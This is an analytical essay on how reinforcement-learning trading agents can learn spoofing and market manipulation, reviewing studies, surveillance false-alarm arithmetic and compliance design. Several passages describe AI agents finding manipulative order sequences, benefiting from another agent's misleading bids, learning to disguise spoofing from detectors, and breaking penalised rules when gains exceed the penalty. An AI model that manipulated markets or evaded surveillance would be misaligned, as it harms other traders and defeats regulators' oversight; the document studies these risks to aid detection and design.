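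Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured this response to the order book in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), using Nasdaq data from April 2023. They call the book buy-heavy if the volume imbalance is above 1/3, meaning the best bid has more than twice the volume of the best ask. The book is sell-heavy below −1/3 and neutral in between. The table gives their figures for Apple shares. The last two columns are the chances that a new order at the best price fills within one second.

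| State of the book | Market buy orders per second | Average size (shares) | Sell order fills | Buy order fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 0.060 | 146 | 0.1048 | 0.2196 |
| Neutral | 0.176 | 111 | 0.1286 | 0.1499 |
| Buy-heavy | 0.525 | 62 | 0.1910 | 0.1180 |

Market buy orders arrived three times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a neutral one. The orders were smaller, but the volume bought still rose from about 20 to 33 shares a second, and a sell order's chance of filling rose by half. An extra bid for just over 617 shares would have been enough to make the average book buy-heavy, since the average queues were 583 shares at the best bid and 600 at the best ask.

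Cartea and colleagues estimated the fill probabilities by adding hypothetical one-share orders to the back of the recorded queues. The probabilities reflect how traders behaved when the book was imbalanced, usually for genuine reasons. Using them to predict the effect of a misleading bid assumes that traders can't tell it from a genuine one.

### A market maker with seven actions

Cartea and colleagues then built a model using these probabilities. At each step, the agent observes its inventory (the number of units it holds, negative if it has sold more than it owned) and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can post a bid or offer for one unit, post a large bid or offer, buy or sell one unit with a market order, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step.

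A large bid makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large offer makes it sell-heavy. The effect outlasts the order because other traders react with a delay and add orders on the same side. At most one unit of a large order can trade, an assumption that keeps the mathematics manageable.

The reward for each step is

r = change in wealth − αq²

where q is the inventory after the step and α, the inventory penalty, sets how much the agent loses by holding a position. Wealth includes the inventory valued at the mid-price, which is equally likely to rise or fall. A filled limit order therefore earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread.

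The 2023 paper defines spoofing as posting a large order on one side of the book and then, at the next step, a limit order on the other, so none of the seven actions is spoofing by itself. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) uses the broader term "manipulation" and defines it by the agent's objective. An agent with units to sell manipulates the book if it posts a large bid, which works against its goal of selling, and then an offer, which serves that goal.

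### Why some penalty levels produce manipulation

The main theorem has two conditions. Let p_ask and p_bid be the probabilities that an offer and a bid fill within one step.

- In a buy-heavy book, an offer is more likely to fill than a bid: p_ask(buy-heavy) > p_bid(buy-heavy).
- In a sell-heavy book, a bid is more likely to fill than an offer: p_bid(sell-heavy) > p_ask(sell-heavy).

Apple meets both, since 0.1910 is greater than 0.1180 and 0.2196 is greater than 0.1048. The theorem also assumes that offers fill more often and bids less often as the book becomes more buy-heavy. Apple meets this assumption too, as the fill probability rises from 0.1048 to 0.1286 to 0.1910 for offers and falls from 0.2196 to 0.1499 to 0.1180 for bids.

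To see why the conditions matter, take an agent that holds one unit and compare the immediate reward from a bid with that from an offer. A filled bid leaves it with two units and a penalty of 4α, while a filled offer leaves it with none. If s is the spread, the bid is better when

α < (p_bid − p_ask) × s / [2(p_ask + 3p_bid)]

In a sell-heavy Apple book, the right-hand side is 0.075s. The average spread s was about 1.17 cents, so the agent does better by bidding if the penalty α is below roughly 0.09 cents, even though it already has a unit to sell. In a buy-heavy book, the right-hand side is negative, so offering is better at any penalty. An agent with a small positive α therefore bids when the book is sell-heavy and offers when it is buy-heavy.

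In a sell-heavy book, placing a large bid instead of a one-unit bid makes an offer at the next step more likely to fill. After a one-unit bid, the next book is buy-heavy only 21 per cent of the time, and the offer fills with an average probability of 0.132. After a large bid, the next book is certain to be buy-heavy, and the average probability is 0.191.

This calculation ignores later rewards, but the theorem includes them. By the theorem, if both conditions hold, some values of α make the manipulative sequence optimal for an agent with units to sell in a sell-heavy book, and for an agent that needs to buy in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, this holds for at least one of the two agents. If α is too high, the agent avoids the risk that its large bid will fill, and at very high values it pays the spread to get rid of its inventory.

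When α is close to zero, the best policy for an agent using only one-unit orders is to post on whichever side is more likely to fill. With Apple's one-second figures, it fills an estimated 0.182 orders a second on average. If it alternates large bids and large offers instead, each order also tilts the book in favour of the next one, and the rate rises to 0.205, an improvement of about 13 per cent.

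All six stocks that Cartea and colleagues examined meet the two conditions at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. This is not very surprising, because the conditions require little more than that traders respond to imbalance in the usual direction. They are also sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails them may still be unsafe.

Cartea and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds the optimal policy, then show that this policy can be manipulative. They computed the policies from known probabilities and did not train an agent from scratch to test whether it would find them, so the title's claim about learning rests on an assumption. Their result establishes an incentive to manipulate, but a poorly trained agent might never find the manipulative policy.

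### When the agent gains from being caught

In this model, the agent is sometimes better off when somebody trades against its large order, which one would usually expect a spoofer to fear. The agent has then bought at the bid and can sell at the ask, and its own order has improved the odds of that sale. Cartea and colleagues' 2024 version reserves the word "spoofing" for cases where the agent does better if the large order does not fill, and calls the other cases manipulation for a round trip.

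With five-second steps and an agent holding two units in a sell-heavy book, only round-trip manipulation appeared for Amazon. For Cisco, both round-trip manipulation and spoofing in the narrow sense appeared, the latter at higher penalties.

The difference arises because the agent can take only one action per step, so a large bid uses up a step in which it could have offered a unit for sale. In Amazon shares, offering one unit for two consecutive steps sells it with a probability of about 69 per cent, while bidding first and offering second gives 57 per cent. In Cisco shares the figures are 15 and 18 per cent. Bidding first therefore speeds up a sale in Cisco but slows it down in Amazon, where the sequence makes money only because of the profit on the bid. Human spoofers such as Coscia kept both orders in the book at once, so they did not face this delay.

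A bid that the agent gains from having filled fits awkwardly with a law based on the intent to cancel.

### Narrow spreads and unreliable bids

Manipulation disappears from the optimal policy as the spread approaches zero, because the right-hand side of the inequality above is proportional to the spread. Halving the spread halves the range of penalties at which the agent with one unit prefers to bid. When the spread is close to zero, limit orders earn almost nothing and market orders cost almost nothing, so the agent might as well trade immediately.

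On an exchange, the minimum tick keeps the spread from getting that small. Apple's average spread was only 17 per cent wider than the one-cent minimum, and Cisco's was less than 2 per cent wider. Both stocks still met the conditions, so although a narrow spread reduces the incentive to spoof, it does not remove it.

Cartea and colleagues also considered large orders that sometimes fail to tilt the book. Their theorem still applies if the order works often enough, and the required success rate depends on how quickly the book changes on its own. Based on their one-second transition figures, an Apple order has to succeed more than 60 per cent of the time and a Cisco order more than 94 per cent. The condition is therefore strictest for Cisco, the stock where tilting the book does most to speed up a sale.

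The price in the model does not respond to the tilt. On an exchange it often would, as Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) explain, and a spoofer could then sell at a better price as well as more quickly. The model also leaves out a possible loss. If a large bid fills because somebody is selling on bad news about the company, the agent is left with shares whose price is about to fall.

### Two learning market makers

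Cartea and colleagues next put two market makers into the same order book, with penalties of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. If both post large orders on the same side, the book becomes imbalanced toward that side. If they post on opposite sides, the effects offset each other. The agents do not observe each other's inventory or compete for fills.

In the offline version, each agent uses the policy it would have used alone. In the online version, the agents start from those policies and continue Q-learning until neither policy has changed for 100,000 steps. The table gives the average number of manipulative sequences in 50 one-second steps, using Amazon's figures.

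| Setting | Both start with no inventory: first agent | Second agent | Both start with four units: first agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 25.22 | 29.25 | 14.92 | 18.52 |
| Together, trained offline | 27.01 | 29.62 | 17.12 | 19.02 |
| Together, trained online | 22.49 | 29.16 | 12.69 | 19.26 |

The first row differs from the published version, whose columns appear to be in the wrong order. An agent alone in the market cannot be affected by the other agent's inventory, but in the published row the first agent produces 14.78 sequences in one case and 18.52 in another, despite starting with four units in both. The discrepancy disappears, both here and in the Cisco results, if the first three figures belong to the first agent and the last three to the second.

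Cartea and colleagues report that adding a second offline agent reduces manipulation when both start with the same inventory. But with the columns rearranged, manipulation increases slightly for both agents in the Amazon example. Each agent can take advantage of the order-book imbalance the other creates.

The finding about online learning holds up better. The first agent manipulates less while the second changes little, so the first benefits from the second's large orders without posting as many of its own. In Cisco shares, with one-second steps and four units each at the start, the first agent stops manipulating altogether while the second averages 13 sequences. The agents never communicate. An investigator may therefore find that one trader tilted the order book and another profited.

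### Liquidity and the profits of spoofing

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a market of 26 traders. Twelve set their prices without looking at the order book. Another twelve use recent orders to estimate which prices are likely to trade, so a misleading order can influence them. The other two are a market maker and a spoofer. The simulator gives the asset an underlying value, and each trader's profit depends on that value at the end of 10,000 time steps.

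The spoofer arrives every 50 steps on average. Each time, it posts a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and an offer to sell one unit. The traders who learn from the order book treat the unfilled bid as evidence that low bids fail, so they bid higher and may reach the spoofer's offer.

Gu and colleagues varied liquidity through the market maker, which posts buy and sell orders at a series of prices. They created nine markets by changing the distance between its buy and sell orders and the spacing between prices on each side. They also compared three ways of pricing the spoofer's sell offer. The first always sets the price one tick above the estimated final value. The second uses the markup that earned the most in a search. The third uses a reinforcement learning policy trained on 2,500 simulations. They averaged the results over 40,000 simulations.

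All three spoofers made money in every market, but the searched and learned versions earned much more than the fixed one, especially where liquidity was low. The table gives the most profitable markup, in ticks.

| Gap between rungs | Ladders 16 ticks apart | Ladders 64 ticks apart | Ladders 256 ticks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ticks | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 ticks | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 100 ticks | 100 | 110 | 140 |

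In the most liquid market, the spoofer did best by selling often for a small profit, while in the least liquid one it sold fewer units at a much higher price. The mid-price rose substantially after a spoofer whose strategy was found by search or by learning entered an illiquid market, but hardly moved in a liquid one. Traders who learned from the order book lost money to these two spoofers. Those who ignored it gained, because the higher bids also reached their sell orders.

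Liquidity protected the market in two ways. The market maker's nearby offers gave the learning traders evidence that low bids could succeed, which offset the effect of the false bid. They also undercut the spoofer's offer, so any buyer the spoofer attracted was likely to trade with the market maker first.

Speed mattered more in liquid markets as well. In the most liquid market, a spoofer arriving every 50 steps earned 34.5 per cent more than one arriving about every 167 steps, compared with only 12.6 per cent more in the least liquid market.

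These results agree with Cartea and colleagues' finding on spreads, although the mechanisms differ. In Cartea and colleagues' model, a wide spread makes a limit order more valuable, while in Gu and colleagues' simulation, a distant market maker leaves room for a higher selling price. In both cases, an agent has more to gain from misleading orders in the thin markets where its ordinary trades already do the most damage.

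The size of the effect is less certain. A trader who offers units above their underlying value can profit without spoofing, and can probably charge more when the market maker's quotes are far away. Gu and colleagues compared markets with and without the spoofer, but did not include a trader who posted the same offers without the 200-unit bid, so the profit figures combine the gain from spoofing with the gain from selling at a markup. The rise in the mid-price is better evidence that the false bids worked.

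### How much the designers supplied

Gu and colleagues fixed the size and position of the false bid in advance, so their learning agent did not discover spoofing and learned only how to price its offer.

The same is true of an early study, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015). Its trader moves around a small grid in which each cell is a level of investment growth and an obstacle represents poor liquidity. The designers gave the trader four honest trading actions, four manipulative versions of them, and the option to do nothing. A manipulative action can shift the obstacle. From one cell, the trader reaches its target in two moves by spoofing and in four by trading honestly.

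Martínez-Miranda and colleagues solved this problem exactly, with full knowledge of the costs and effects of each action. When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most cells. It was no longer optimal in any cell when they raised the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 to represent a fine. Spoofing remained optimal in some cells even when it had only a one in ten chance of shifting the obstacle. The study included spoofing in the trader's set of available actions. That was a reasonable place to start in 2015, but it leaves open whether an agent without that action would find an equivalent.

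Cartea and colleagues come closer to answering that, because their agent has to assemble the sequence from separate orders. But it is odd to call the large order innocuous. It has the same chance of filling as a one-unit order and can trade no more than one unit, so the agent's only reason to choose it is that it tilts the order book more. On an exchange, a large order may be an honest attempt to trade a large amount, and far more of it could fill than the trader wanted.

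Stronger evidence of discovery comes from David Byrd's simulations, in which an agent rewarded only for profit found spoofing by trial and error.

### What an execution agent would need

Unlike a market maker, an execution agent with shares to sell is normally not allowed to post bids, so it can't place the misleading order. It can post large orders only on the sell side, where they make its own shares harder to sell. In the Apple data, a sell order's chance of filling within a second drops from 0.1286 in a neutral book to 0.1048 in a sell-heavy one. Such an agent learns to hide its size, as Cheridito and Weiss's did.

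Some common permissions make spoofing possible again. The most obvious is permission to post bids during a sale, which a designer might grant so that the agent can earn the spread while it waits or buy back units it sold too cheaply. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang treated spoofing as an explicit action and derived the best way to use it while liquidating a large position, so it can clearly help an execution agent that is allowed to bid.

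A limit on the size of opposing orders would help. In the average Apple book, a 100-share bid raises the volume imbalance only to 0.06, far below the buy-heavy threshold of 1/3. But if a book were already close to the threshold, the same bid could push it over, and the agent could learn to wait for such a book.

Spoofing also becomes possible again when an agent serves several clients. An agent buying for client A and selling for client B could display A's whole order as one large bid, sell B's shares to the buyers this attracts, then withdraw the bid and continue buying for A in small pieces. As with the two-speed strategy, A bears the cost, because the large bid may raise the price A later pays.

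Access to a second market has a similar effect. If an agent sells shares in one market and is allowed to bid for the same shares, or for a related future, in another, it can place the misleading bid where nobody compares it with the sale. Cartea and colleagues note that fragmented markets make such sequences harder to detect. Gu and colleagues cite Stenfors and colleagues, who found cross-market spoofing viable in some pairs of currency markets.

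A sell-only agent can also gain from a misleading offer if its reward depends on a later benchmark. Suppose it has sold 8,000 of 10,000 shares and its performance is measured against the closing price. If it displays the last 2,000 as a single offer and this lowers the close by three cents, its performance on the first 8,000 improves by $240 relative to the benchmark. It could withdraw the offer just before the close.

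### Whether a deadline replaces the inventory penalty

Execution agents usually have a deadline, with a forced sale at the end, instead of the inventory penalty αq². Both give the agent a reason to sell. Cartea and colleagues found that a time limit does not remove manipulation. When they solved their model for 30 steps, the manipulative sequence could occur at any point, though it mostly occurred when the inventory was close to zero. However, they kept the inventory penalty and did not force a sale at the end, so they did not test a deadline on its own.

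Their probabilities allow a rough version of that test. Suppose the book is neutral and an agent has five seconds to sell its last share. It can offer the share every second, or post a large bid in the first second and offer the share in the other four. The table shows its chance of selling at the ask in time with each strategy.

| Stock | Offer for five seconds | Large bid first, then offer for four |
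|---|---|---|
| Apple | 52.2% | 49.3% |
| Cisco | 8.2% | 11.9% |

In Apple shares, the agent sells less often if it spends a second on the bid. In Cisco shares, the bid raises its chance of selling by almost half, because a buy-heavy book lasts longer and makes a larger difference to each offer. The financial gain is still tiny. Selling at the ask instead of the bid earns about one cent more a share, so raising the chance of a sale by 3.7 percentage points is worth less than 0.04 cents a share before fees. An agent would need a great many live orders to learn that the bid helps, but could easily learn it in a simulator.

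A deadline also deters manipulation less than the inventory penalty does. Under the inventory penalty, if the large bid fills, the agent holds two units and incurs four times the penalty for one at every step until it sells. With only a deadline, the agent buys the extra unit at the bid and, at worst, sells it at the bid when time runs out, which on average costs nothing in a model where the mid-price has no trend. A plain shortfall reward therefore resembles an inventory penalty close to zero, the range in which Cartea and colleagues' agent manipulates most readily.

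Some designers add a penalty for unsold shares to make the agent finish sooner. In this model, a high enough penalty also removes the incentive to post the misleading bid, but the client then pays the spread more often. A moderate penalty has the most effect early in a large order. Cartea and colleagues derive an upper bound on the penalty at which manipulation could still be profitable. In a neutral Apple book, that bound is about ten times lower with ten units left than with one. An agent allowed to bid might therefore sell normally for most of the order and post misleading bids only for the last few units.

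## Why honest execution can look like spoofing to surveillance

An agent that posts misleading bids only for the last few units of an order leaves little trace among the many orders it cancels for ordinary reasons. Brokers, exchanges and regulators run surveillance systems that search order records for suspicious patterns and raise alerts for a person to review. An alert is not a finding of abuse. The records don't show why anyone placed or cancelled an order, so the systems look for patterns that spoofing usually produces, and honest execution produces many of the same ones.

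### What the systems measure

The EU Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014) lists indicators of possible manipulation that firms and regulators must take into account. The one closest to spoofing is placing orders that change the best prices, or the visible order book more generally, and removing them before they execute. Others include trading that reverses direction within a short period and trading that causes a price change that later reverses. Under the regulation, these indicators "shall not necessarily be deemed, in themselves, to constitute market manipulation".

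A more detailed regulation from the European Union (2021) adds that the misleading orders in layering and spoofing are often placed away from the best price. A high ratio of cancelled orders, possibly combined with a measure of order size, can support a suspicion of these practices. These descriptions contain no numerical thresholds, so each firm has to decide what counts as large or high.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) now allow firms to measure the indicators over periods shorter or longer than a trading day, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to algorithmic trading and less liquid instruments. An agent whose cancellation rate looks normal over a whole day may therefore attract attention for a high rate over ten seconds.

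The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers in the United States, defines a three-step pattern of disruptive quoting and trading. According to the National Law Review's *FINRA Issues Notice Regarding Disruptive Quoting and Trading Activity Rule Changes*, a party first enters several limit orders on one side that change supply and demand. It then enters one or more orders on the other side, which trade, and finally cancels the original orders. The pattern has to be frequent, but none of the three steps refers to the party's intent.

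The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has judged the size of orders relative to the market at the time. In a case against a hedge fund manager, the FCA (2020) called his orders large compared with the average order in the same shares. The FCA's *Market Watch 67* (2021) describes a bond futures trader whose large orders disappeared within a few seconds without trading.

The table applies these measurements to the log from the earlier thought experiment, in which large bids helped a small offer get filled, and to a hypothetical agent that honestly buys 60,000 units for a client over the same month.

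| Measurement | Log with misleading bids | Honest buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Bids cancelled | 99% | 90% |
| Usual time before cancellation | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Size of each bid | 500 units | 500 units |
| Price levels used at once | 3 | 3 |
| Units bought | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Units sold | 24,000 | 0 |

The honest buyer and the spoofer differ little in the first four rows, and a faster market would narrow the difference in order lifetimes. They differ completely in the last row, because the honest buyer never sells. A surveillance system that counts only cancellations would flag both.

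### Honest reasons for cancelling

The most common reason is repricing. An agent that wants to stay at the best bid has to cancel and repost its order whenever that bid moves. If the bid moves 40 times in an hour and four of the agent's orders trade, the agent cancels 90 per cent of its orders, and each lasts about 90 seconds. In a market that moves ten times as fast, each order would last about nine seconds.

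Stacked orders can arise in the same way. Cheridito and Weiss's agent regularly redistributes its offers over several prices, so its log contains both stacked orders and repeated cancellations. However, the agent can only sell, so it never buys after cancelling.

An agent may also cancel orders because it has traded elsewhere. Suppose it needs 500 more shares and posts a bid for 500 on each of three venues. When one bid trades, the agent immediately cancels the other two. This timing can look incriminating. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell* describes a UK case in which traders cancelled large orders just as their smaller orders on the opposite side traded.

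Here the trade and the cancellations are on the same side, which suggests an innocent explanation. But the three bids together showed demand for 1,500 shares when the client wanted 500, so they overstated demand to other traders. The agent could avoid this by splitting the 500 shares among the venues, though it would probably take longer to buy them.

Exploratory orders tend to be short-lived because the agent cancels them when it returns to its learned policy. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 decisions a month and picks a random action in 1 per cent of them. One of these 200 random actions might be an unusually large bid that the learned policy would never have placed. At the next step, the agent follows that policy again and cancels the bid. If a step lasts a fifth of a second, so does the bid. Unless the firm had recorded which actions were random, a reviewer would see only large, brief orders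 with no trading reason behind them.

Some probing is hard to call innocent even when no order is misleading. The EU's examples of manipulation include "ping orders", small orders entered to find out how much hidden volume is waiting. An agent that learns to send small orders because the response reveals hidden sellers fits this description.

The fourth cause is a thinning order book. Suppose an agent bids for 500 of the 5,000 shares sought at the best price, or 10 per cent. Other buyers then withdraw until bids for only 600 shares are left, and the agent's unchanged order makes up 83 per cent of them. The agent cancels too, to avoid being the only buyer if the others withdrew on bad news. The next seller pushes the price down. The record now shows a dominant order that was cancelled just before the price fell.

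A firm could see what happened by measuring the order's share of the book both when the agent placed the order and when it cancelled. The firm can't simply ignore alerts in thin markets, because Gu and colleagues found spoofing most rewarding there.

### Two clients in one log

Checking for trades on the opposite side of the market clears an agent that only buys or only sells, but this check fails when a broker's records mix several clients' trades.

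Suppose client A wants to buy 50,000 shares, client B wants to sell 20,000, and their broker gives each order to a separate agent. A's agent keeps bids for 500 shares each at 49.98, 49.99 and 50.00. B's agent offers 100 shares at a time at 50.02. Another trader buys B's 100 shares, others raise their bids to 50.01, and A's agent cancels its three bids and reposts them a cent higher.

Neither agent has any information about the other, but in the broker's combined record several large bids appear, a small sale follows, and the large bids disappear. These are FINRA's three steps, and if the pattern occurs 200 times in a day, it is also frequent. Rising demand causes both B's sale and the price change that makes A's agent reprice, so a statistical test could correctly find that A's cancellations cluster just after B's sales, even though neither agent has misled anyone.

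Over the day, A's agent posts 600 large bids, and 100 of them trade, which completes its order. B's agent posts 250 small offers, and 200 trade. The large orders therefore trade 17 per cent of the time and the small ones 80 per cent. The evidence against Coscia included a similar gap, though his large orders traded far less often.

An investigator first needs to know whose orders they were. Venues record clients by short codes that brokers map to full identities, and the FCA warns that errors in this mapping can limit effective surveillance. With correct codes, the investigator can separate the combined log into a buyer's orders and a seller's. The clients' original timestamped instructions would then show whether A had asked for 50,000 shares before the first bid appeared.

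What happens after each cancellation also matters. A's agent reposts its bids a cent higher and eventually buys every share A wanted, whereas the trader in the thought experiment displayed bids for 600,000 units in total and bought only 6,000.

Orders placed by two different parties can still be layering. The FCA (2022) describes a trader who placed an order he wanted filled while a colleague placed a much larger one on the opposite side to create a false impression of supply or demand. FINRA's rule, as printed in the SEC's *Exhibit 5*, explicitly covers acting in concert.

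With two programs, the investigator would look for a connection between their designs. A's agent might receive B's orders as an input, or one reward might cover both clients, as in the earlier examples where one client paid for another's gain.

To test whether A's agent received information about B's orders, the investigator could rerun the market in a simulator with B's offers coming from an unrelated broker. An agent with no access to B's orders would behave exactly as before. If A's agent posted fewer large bids, or stopped cancelling them after the small sales, its original bids probably served B.

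This test would miss an agent that had learned from a shared reward to display large bids whenever anyone was selling. The investigator could detect that by training a second agent on A's costs alone and checking whether it also displayed such large bids.

### Why most alerts may be false

If spoofing is rare, most of the alerts from even an accurate detector can be false. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained several neural networks to recognise spoofing in a simulated market from sequences of 20 order messages by one trader. The full data contained 2,611,707 sequences, 3.2 per cent of them from a spoofer. Byrd kept a fifth for testing, about 505,400 honest sequences and 16,900 spoofing ones.

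One network raised 88 false alarms and missed four spoofing sequences. Its false-alarm rate was 88 / 505,400, or about 0.017 per cent, and it caught more than 99.9 per cent of the spoofing. In the test, 99.5 per cent of its alerts were correct.

That last figure depends on how common spoofing is. If p is the proportion of sequences that are spoofing, the proportion of alerts that are correct is

p × detection rate / [p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

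Suppose one sequence in 10,000 is spoofing, or 100 in a million. The network catches practically all 100 but also raises about 174 false alarms, so only about 100 of 274 alerts are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for the more accurate network that Byrd finally chose, which raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

| Proportion of spoofing | Correct alerts, 88 false alarms in the test | Correct alerts, 36 false alarms in the test |
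|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (Byrd's data) | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36% | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 12% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real exchange, because people can count only the spoofing they detect. The rate of spoofing probably also differs between markets. Byrd cites a study of Korea Exchange data that found evidence of widespread spoofing, and an alert in such a market would be more credible.

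The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain, because none of the honest traders in Byrd's simulation was a broker's agent repricing a client's large order all day. Most traded at random, on their own estimates of value, or on short-term price moves they predicted from the order book. If brokers' agents triggered false alarms ten times as often as these traders, and the spoofing rate were one in 10,000, only 5 per cent of alerts about the agents would be correct.

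An honest agent's false alarms come from its habits. If its way of repricing resembles layering once, it will do so hundreds of times, so it gets little protection from FINRA's requirement of a frequent pattern, or from a rule that requires several alerts about the same trader before an investigation. Such a rule would help if false alarms were random. A trader who sends 10,000 messages a day produces 500 sequences and, at the first network's rate, would then cause a false alarm about once every eleven or twelve days. The chance of three in one day would be roughly one in 10,000.

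A second check works better if it uses different information. Suppose a reviewer compares what a trader displayed with what it eventually bought, and 95 per cent of spoofers but only 5 per cent of the honest traders with alerts fail this check. If one sequence in 10,000 is spoofing, spoofers make up 36 per cent of the traders with alerts and 92 per cent of those who also fail the check. If one in 100,000 is, the figures are 5 and 52 per cent. For an execution agent, the client's parent order is the obvious source of such information, since the exchange's records don't show it.

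### Evidence from real markets

Byrd could count errors because he knew which simulated traders were spoofing, but nobody has a complete list of the spoofers on a real exchange. In *Detection and analysis of occurrences of spoofing in the Brazilian capital market*, Mendonça and De Genaro (2020) used a brokerage firm's order records to rebuild the order book for ten stocks in the Ibovespa, Brazil's main share index. According to Byrd, the records identified each trader by a consistent anonymous code, and the search for spoofing used a decision tree designed by experts.

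Mendonça and De Genaro found six possible cases of spoofing, all at the beginning or end of trading. This shows that a brokerage can narrow its records to few enough cases for people to review individually. It does not give an accuracy rate, since the six cases are only possible ones and the number of missed cases is unknown. The timing is also ambiguous, because a spoofer may prefer those periods, but an honest agent near its deadline also has reason to change its orders more often.

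Labels can also come from cases that regulators have already pursued. Byrd describes a study by Li and colleagues that used Chinese data released after publicised enforcement actions and could identify the days when spoofing had occurred. Such tests measure how well a method finds the kind of spoofing that regulators already catch.

There is even less evidence on the number of alerts. *Market Watch 67* reports that the FCA received about 150 million order book messages a day from UK share-trading venues, combined them into a single record and searched it with its own algorithms. It doesn't report how many alerts these algorithms raised or how many were false.

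As a rough estimate, if 150 million messages a day formed 7.5 million sequences of 20, a detector that raised 88 false alarms in Byrd's test would raise about 1,300 a day. If each took 15 minutes to review, they would occupy about 40 people full time. The FCA uses different methods, so its actual workload could be much smaller or larger.

The same newsletter describes a case similar to that of an honest but badly behaved agent. The FCA's algorithms flagged an algorithmic trading firm for its possible effect on the market. After the FCA made enquiries, the firm adjusted the algorithm and its controls, and the FCA took no enforcement action.

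### Regulators' use of AI in 2026

Some regulators now use machine learning to produce alerts or help staff assess them. India's market regulator, Sebi, has gone furthest of those whose results have been publicly reported. Business Standard's *From trades to balance sheets, Sebi widens its AI-powered surveillance net* reports that most of Sebi's enforcement actions over trading are based on alerts from its own AI models. Most of the alerts could still be wrong. For example, if Sebi received 10,000 alerts and brought 50 cases, 45 of them from alerts, 90 per cent of its cases would have begun with an alert, but fewer than one alert in 200 would have led to a case.

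Chakraborty and Bhatia, in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*, cite an unnamed source who said Sebi acted against a JPMorgan unit six days after its systems flagged trading in a new closing auction. An AI alert was one of several factors. Sebi lifted a trading ban after impounding the alleged gains, and its investigation continues. Officials still have to review the AI systems' output and make sure decisions can withstand legal scrutiny.

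South Korea's financial supervisor has tested a system that pinpoints suspected price manipulation in cryptocurrency trading to the second. KBS World's *Bourse* reports that the system found the periods that earlier investigations had identified, along with new ones. Finding the known periods is good evidence that it detects familiar manipulation. The new periods could be manipulation that investigators had missed or false alarms, and only further investigation can show which.

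Elsewhere the plans are less specific. CFTC chairman Michael Selig says his agency is building AI for market surveillance (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The FCA is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases but leave difficult judgments to people (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026). For honest execution agents, faster review could matter more than faster detection if the reviewer has the client's instructions as well as the order log.

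### Manipulation that surveillance misses

A firm can reduce false alarms by making its system less sensitive, but it will then miss more spoofing. In an extreme example from Byrd's tests, a detector that used only the size of orders raised no false alarms but missed 92 per cent of the spoofing sequences.

Some surveillance fails because the data are incomplete. Byrd describes a study in which a network that received only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump scheme but not spoofing. Cancelled orders are the main evidence of spoofing, and a record of trades leaves them out. The FCA has found a similar gap at firms that trade through web-based platforms. These firms may miss layering and spoofing if they do not capture all their unexecuted orders, according to FX News Group's *FCA voices concerns about MAR compliance of web-based trading platforms*.

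Weak surveillance systems are also a continuing problem in the United States. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports that FINRA found some firms had no surveillance that could detect a range of schemes, including spoofing and layering.

Surveillance can also miss misleading bids on one venue paired with sales on another, because each venue has records of only half the pattern. Under the EU's 2026 changes, national regulators will exchange data on share orders from four designated venues, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). This should make some cross-border cases easier to find, but at first it covers only shares. An agent that bids for a future while selling the related shares would still be hard to detect from those records.

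A search for large cancelled orders would miss some learned strategies even if the data were complete. Cartea and colleagues' agent can gain when its large bid trades, so it has less to cancel. A system that examines one trader at a time would also miss a pair like their two market makers, where one agent's large orders help the other.

An agent might also learn to avoid detection. Byrd describes work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as market making while a detector learned to recognise the disguised orders. A designer who penalises an execution agent for every alert creates a similar incentive, because the agent can avoid the penalty by trading honestly or by placing misleading orders that the detector doesn't recognise.

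## Building compliance into the reward or the permitted actions

To make an agent follow a rule, a designer can penalise it for each alert, remove actions from its choices, constrain training so that violations stay below a limit, or check every order just before it goes to the exchange. These methods guarantee different things, but each needs a definition of a violation that a program can apply. Such a definition is easy to write for a limit on order size, but nobody has a complete one for spoofing.

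### Removing actions

An action mask marks each action as permitted or forbidden in the current state. The agent can choose only permitted actions, even while exploring. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) uses such a mask for a currency-trading agent. If the agent chooses a quantity, the designer can set a maximum instead. The execution agent in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) has a hard cap on the shares it trades per step, to prevent oversized trades when liquidity is thin.

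Forbidding an action guarantees that the agent will never take it, but does not prevent the agent from combining permitted actions. An agent that may only sell will never post a bid. However, *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a rule forbids single orders of 60 lots, an agent can still place six orders of 10 lots at the same price. Removing an action also removes its honest uses, such as bidding to buy back shares that the agent sold too cheaply.

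### Penalising violations in the reward

The designer can instead leave the action available and subtract a penalty when the agent uses it:

r′ = r − λc

Here c is 1 if the step breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty doesn't guarantee compliance, because an agent that maximises reward will break the rule whenever doing so saves more than λ. If λ is 50 dollars, the agent will commit a violation that saves 80. Raising λ to 100 dollars would prevent this, but not in a thin market where the same violation saves 300.

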